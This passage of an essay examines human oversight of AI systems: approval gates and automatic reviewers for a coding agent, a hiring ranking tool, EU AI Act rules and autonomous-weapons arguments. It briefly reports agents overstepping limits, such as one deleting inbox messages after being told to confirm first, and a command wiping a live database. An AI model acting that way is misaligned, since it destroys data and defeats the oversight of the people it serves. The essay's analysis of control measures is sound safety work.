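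Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't cover the shop's agent, but it would cover an automatic reviewer that replaced the hiring manager. It requires that natural persons can effectively oversee a high-risk system, so a program can't be the overseer. A program could be one of the oversight measures the provider builds in, as long as a competent person can monitor the results, override them and stop the system. It won't be clear whether that is enough until the standard and guidelines are published. Where two people must confirm a biometric match, a program can't replace either of them. Under data protection law, an employer that removed the manager could hardly deny that the rejections were solely automated.

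Failure is hard to notice because a missed command produces no prompt. The shop can watch for developers who routinely overrule blocks, and can plant errors that depend on facts outside the conversation. It should also check the handover, because someone called back after the agent has worked unattended for four hours may have no idea what it has been doing.

### Limit in advance what the system can do

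A limit on what the agent can do works even if nobody is paying attention. Besides confining the agent to a copy of the database, the shop can give it an account that can't delete live records. An instruction is less reliable because the agent can fail to follow it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway.

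Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, argues that people can keep meaningful control over a weapon that nobody supervises after launch if they set limits on its use beforehand. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its operators can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are indoors. They can also restrict its range and flying time, and require several sensors to agree before it fires. Each restriction rules out some possible outcomes. A soldier who throws a grenade can't call it back either, yet we don't usually say that he lacked control of it. Wood concludes that demanding live control over every attack would amount to a disguised ban that would also cover missile defences in use today.

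He attaches three conditions. The operators must know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, they must act in good faith, and the weapon must not keep learning in the field. He also says he is not arguing for using such weapons.

The argument about limits is strong, but Wood's idea of control is weak. On his account, someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is using it negligently. That helps assign blame but doesn't protect the people below. For a designer, the restrictions matter much more than whether they count as "control".

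A coding agent is also less predictable than an anti-tank weapon, because a command line lets it do almost anything its account permits. A list of forbidden commands will always miss some harmful ones, so the limits should apply to what the agent can access.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, similarly argues in a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that a last-minute human override is the least reliable safeguard where the stakes are highest, because time is short and information is poor. Suppose intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. If the driver's behaviour is a systematic enough clue for a soldier to use, a model could use it too. If the situation is too new for the model, a frightened soldier with seconds to decide is unlikely to do better.

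Santoro offers no measurements, and his claim assumes, as he says, that the operator has no more information than the system. A developer who can open the hosting company's control panel has more. But most approval gates show the developer only a command and a button, and his argument applies to those.

People seldom set such limits when the choice is left to them. Yan's participants mostly chose to be asked each time. Only 16 of their 140 rules were "never" rules, but those blocked 31 overreaching actions with no further effort. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* cites a tentative finding from 10,008 code repositories that more than 99% of the files that configure an agent contain no limits on its permissions. Some teams will have set limits elsewhere, but the maker or the administrator should probably supply them as defaults. Developers might welcome this. When Wu and colleagues asked what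 would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers involved making agents bounded, observable or reversible.

Limits on an agent fail when people make exceptions to them. For example, somebody gives the agent the live password to fix something urgent, and nobody revokes it afterwards. A growing list of exceptions is a sign that the limits are failing, and a backup that won't restore is a worse one. Limits also do nothing about harm the agent can do within its permissions, such as putting a wrong price on a page it may edit.

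### Move human judgment to purposes and thresholds

Every system that sorts people or actions wrongly flags some and wrongly clears others, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Santoro thinks the balance between missed threats and harmed civilians should be set in doctrine, for which political and legal authorities are accountable, rather than by a soldier looking at a van. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a gradual change in the pattern of engagements.

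In hiring, the cut-off score sets the balance. Suppose 30 of the 300 applicants would make good supervisors. With a cut-off of 70 points, 20 people pass and 12 of them are good, so the employer loses 18 good candidates. With a cut-off of 50, 80 people pass and 24 of them are good. At three minutes a file, the lower cut-off takes three more hours of reading and finds 12 more good candidates. Many employers would accept the extra reading, but the manager never gets to consider it because the vendor chose the cut-off of 70.

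The head of personnel should make this choice with people who know what it affects. Warehouse staff, one of whom may well have run a kitchen, could say which kinds of experience prepare someone for the job. Rejected applicants know what the form left out. They are hard to recruit because they have no organisation and little reason to help, so the employer may have to pay a few of them or ask a union or job centre for help. For public agencies, Green's proposal would also require approval from the public or elected officials.

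Santoro would extend accountability to these people by degree, much as military law separates honest mistakes from negligence. An engineer who followed sound procedures would be less accountable than one who ignored a known fault.

This can also become control in name only. A consultation held after the contract is signed, about settings only the vendor can change, gives nobody any control. The test of a consultation is whether it changed any settings. Another warning sign is a threshold older than the current version of the software. Even good thresholds don't guarantee that anyone looks at the individual case, so applicants still need a way to get errors corrected.

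### Do not use the system for this purpose

Refusal is the right choice when no feasible combination of the other measures reaches the pass mark, or when the people affected have good grounds to reject the purpose itself. Suchman's case for democratic refusal of a war is an example of the second reason. Wood defends unsupervised weapons but still thinks there are probably some that nobody should deploy.

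Refusal can be narrow. The shop might keep the agent for page layouts and test code and never let it near payment records.

The main argument against dropping the tool is that the old method may be worse. A manager who reads 300 files by hand may favour people who resemble her, so the employer should test her decisions the same way it tested the tool. Managers may also start using AI unofficially. If they get no extra time, some of them will paste applications into a chatbot, leaving the employer with no log, settings page or vendor to consult. If managers spend only twenty seconds on each file, it is a sign that the employer has dropped the tool without reducing their workload.

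### Is a weak gate better than nothing?

Even a bad approval gate stops some dangerous commands, so nobody should remove one before something better is running. If a company's agents attempt 50 dangerous commands a year and its developers stop about 14% of them, as the testers did in Anthropic's August study, the gate prevents seven.

With an automatic reviewer already in place, human approval added only 0.6 percentage points in that study, which for this shop means stopping one more dangerous command every three or four years. If ten developers each answer 120 prompts a day at five seconds a prompt, they together spend almost 370 hours a year on approvals. Spending a few of those hours testing backups would protect the shop far more.

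The opposite objection is that a weak gate does harm because it reassures people. A director might give the agent the live password because "a human approves everything". I don't know of a good measurement of this effect, but even a small one could cancel a weak gate's benefit. A gate that stops 14% of dangerous commands lets 86% through, so if it leads the shop to take risks that raise the number of attempts by 16%, the whole benefit is gone. The objection matters much less for a strong gate, because a reviewer that stops 89% would keep some benefit until attempts had risen about ninefold.

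An organization can meet both objections by keeping the weak approval step during the changeover but giving it no weight as a safeguard in any decision about what the agent may do. Some approval prompts are also worth keeping for reasons other than safety. The manager at Garner Health, for example, wants to approve messages because they go out in his name.

### A recommendation for the coding agent

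The shop should sort the agent's actions by what a mistake would cost and how quickly someone could undo it. The figures below are examples, and a bigger shop would set higher ones.

| Harm and reversibility | Examples | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Under €100, and the developer can restore it within an hour | Reading code, editing a copy | Let the agent act without asking |
| Up to €5,000, restorable within four hours, and no lasting harm to customers | Changing page layouts, restarting a service | Use an automatic reviewer that reliably stops at least 80% of planted errors |
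| Anything worse | Deleting live records, issuing refunds, emailing customers | Give the agent no permission; a developer does it after checking the facts with a colleague |

An action goes in the bottom row if it fails either test, however minor it looks. If the reviewer falls short of its 80% target, every action in the middle row moves to the bottom row until the reviewer meets the target.

Suppose that 45 of the 50 dangerous commands a year would need permissions the agent no longer has, which leaves five for the reviewer to catch. A reviewer that stops 89% of them lets one through about every two years. The five may be subtler than the commands in Anthropic's study, so the shop should also plan for a reviewer that stops only half. Two or three would then get through each year and, if the limits hold, each would lose the shop at most €5,000 and four hours' work.

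The developer now makes perhaps two serious decisions a week and can give each ten minutes. Two decisions a week are too few for a seeded test of any precision, so the shop has to rely on the colleague, the control panel and a trial restore. It should run the old prompts alongside the new arrangement for a month, then turn the old prompts off.

The command that wipes "shop_test" would fail under this arrangement, because the name points to the live database, where the agent's account can't delete anything. It would fail whether or not the developer had allowed every Python script last spring.

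### A recommendation for the ranking tool

A wrongful rejection harms someone who never agreed to the risk, and in practice it cannot be undone once another person has the job. I would therefore ask the employer to meet the same 80% standard, so the approval step should find at least 80% of the people the tool wrongly rejects.

The manager's sign-off can't achieve that, and no test is needed to show it, because she can't correct errors in files she hasn't opened. If the errors are spread evenly over the 280 rejected applicants and she reads 40 of those files at random, she will find about one error in seven, even with perfect judgment. To find four in five, she would have to read 224 files, which would take more than eleven hours. Reading all 300 would take fifteen. Friction, rotation and a better screen don't change these numbers.

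For a vacancy of this size, the employer should not use the tool to rank or reject anyone, since three people can read 100 files each in five hours. Software could still check whether an applicant holds a licence that the job legally requires, as long as applicants can see and correct the result. Before anyone starts reading, the head of personnel and a few warehouse staff should write down what counts as supervisory experience. The employer should also drop the prediction of who will stay two years, because it doesn't measure ability.

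An employer with 50,000 applications a year can't do this, because reading them all would take 2,500 hours. It could keep a ranking tool under stricter conditions. Staff and applicants' representatives would help set the categories and the cut-off. Every rejected applicant would be told that a tool was involved and have 14 days to ask for a person to look again, while the job stayed open. For each type of job, recruiters who can't see the scores would read a random sample of rejected files, looking for people who met the published requirements but whom the tool marked as failing them. Reading 150 files would take less than eight hours, and if the recruiters found no such errors, the employer could be reasonably confident that fewer than 2% of the rejected files contained one. If they found any, the employer would hold the rejections until somebody had found the cause and a new sample had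 no errors.

The woman who ran the hospital kitchen would have a fair chance under either arrangement. At the small employer, somebody would read her file. At the large one, the first sample would probably reveal a rule that ignores every kitchen, hotel and hospital, and if it didn't, she would have two weeks to point out the problem.
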